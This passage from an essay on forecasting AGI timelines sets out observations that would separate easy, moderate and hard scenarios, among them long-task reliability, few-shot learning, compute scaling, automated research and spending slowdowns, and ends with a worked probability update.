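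A more basic objection is that the field may not yet agree on what counts as evidence. If so, more data won't settle the argument, because people will keep assigning different chances to the same result. Forecasters could reduce this problem by writing those chances down before the result comes in.

*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from early 2025, listed signs of fast progress and predicted that nearly all of them would appear in 2026 if AGI was only a few years away. Some clearly have, including rapid growth in capital spending and very high scores on difficult mathematics. In the essay's slow scenario, models would also struggle with problems that take people more than a few hours, but they can now do software tasks that take people much longer than that. The evidence is much weaker for two other signs of fast progress, continuous learning and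 competence at messy work without clear right answers.

### Observations that would separate the scenarios

The most useful observations are those that would be likely in one scenario and surprising in another.

| Observation | Favours easy | Favours moderate | Favours hard | Visible by 2028? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability on long, unfamiliar tasks | Models do nearly as well in new fields as in software | The gap narrows as models grow | The gap stays the same as models grow | Yes |
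| Learning from few examples | Models learn a new job about as quickly as people | Models need fewer examples each year, but still far more than people | Models improve only after retraining on large datasets | Yes |
| Capability gained per unit of compute | A little more compute closes the remaining gaps | Each tenfold increase brings a steady gain | Gains on unfamiliar tasks shrink towards zero | Mostly |
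| Research completed without human help | AI finishes months-long projects and progress accelerates | AI does most of the work but people still choose the direction | Automation rises while progress slows | Partly |
| Progress when spending slows | It continues at nearly the same pace | It slows along with spending | It had already stalled while spending was rising | Only if spending slows early |

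The panel's median expert expected a model to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. If the length of task that models can complete at that success rate has kept doubling every four to seven months since May 2026, it will reach eight hours between late 2026 and early 2027. These forecasts, like earlier ones, would then have proved too slow. But many sceptics would also expect models to reach eight hours by then, so it shouldn't change their minds much.

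A better test would use long tasks from fields that developers haven't trained models on, with experts judging the whole result. Even then, a high average score could mislead. As the RAND review notes, a system that beats people in 80% of fields may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the other 20% require. Evaluators should therefore report scores in the weakest fields separately and check whether those scores improve with each new model.

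To test learning from few examples, the 2025 essay suggests checking whether an AI gets better at selling a product over 500 sales pitches, or makes progress on a hard problem after several days of work. Researchers could run this experiment now and compare the AI's learning curve with that of a person new to the job. They would also have to check whether the improvement carries over to a different product, because an AI could produce the same curve by saving notes about one product.

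On *compute*, both sides expect larger models to keep improving on benchmarks, so better scores can't show which side is right. The RAND review suggests watching whether training runs costing $10 billion or more bring gains on genuinely new problems. It estimated that the largest runs in early 2026 cost up to $1 billion. If costs keep rising 3.5-fold a year, the first $10 billion run will come around the end of 2027, with results likely in 2028.

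The choice of score can also make a steady improvement look like a sudden leap. If a model must get all ten steps of a task right, raising its accuracy on each step from 80% to 90% raises its success rate from 11% to 35%. Researchers should therefore measure accuracy on the individual steps as well.

*Five Hinge‑Questions* proposes tracking how long training takes. If the fastest runs in mid-2027 take only a quarter of the time that equally large runs took 18 months earlier, without a new generation of chips, that would be strong evidence, according to the essay, that AI is improving its own software. A commenter objects that a company could shorten training just as much by using more chips at once. Measuring the total computation needed to reach a fixed level of ability would avoid that problem.

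Evidence about *automated research* is harder to get, because AI companies hold most of it. The RAND review suggests that forecasters with long timelines should reconsider if AI can complete several-week software projects by itself or substantially automates more than half of AI research. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development in August 2026, so a company could report passing the second threshold well before 2028.

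Companies' own reports may exaggerate how much AI speeds up their work. In a 2025 trial by METR, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. The tools have improved much since then, but the trial shows why outsiders need to measure finished work. Even an accurate measure of the speedup wouldn't be enough, since AI may have to do more of the research just to keep progress at its current pace. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) notes that experts still disagree about what such measurements imply. The clearest sign of the easy scenario would be faster progress without faster growth in chips or staff.

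A slowdown in spending would test the role of money most directly, but it may not come before 2028, and its full effect on new models might not show until 2029 or 2030.

*From AGI to ASI* (2026) considers it possible that current methods will reach their limits by the end of the decade, just when budgets may stop growing. It may then be hard to tell what caused a slowdown in progress. Forecasters could compare companies that cut spending with companies that didn't. If progress slowed equally at both, a lack of better methods would be the more likely cause.

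Each year without AGI is also evidence. If effort keeps tripling, R will reach 9 by the end of 2028. With the boundaries used above for 2040 and a log-uniform prior within each scenario, that covers about 86% of the easy range and none of the other two. A forecaster who started with equal probabilities for the three scenarios and saw no AGI by then should lower the probability of the easy scenario to 7% and raise the moderate and hard scenarios to 47% each. If AGI hasn't arrived by the end of 2032, the moderate scenario falls to 24% and the hard scenario rises to 76%.
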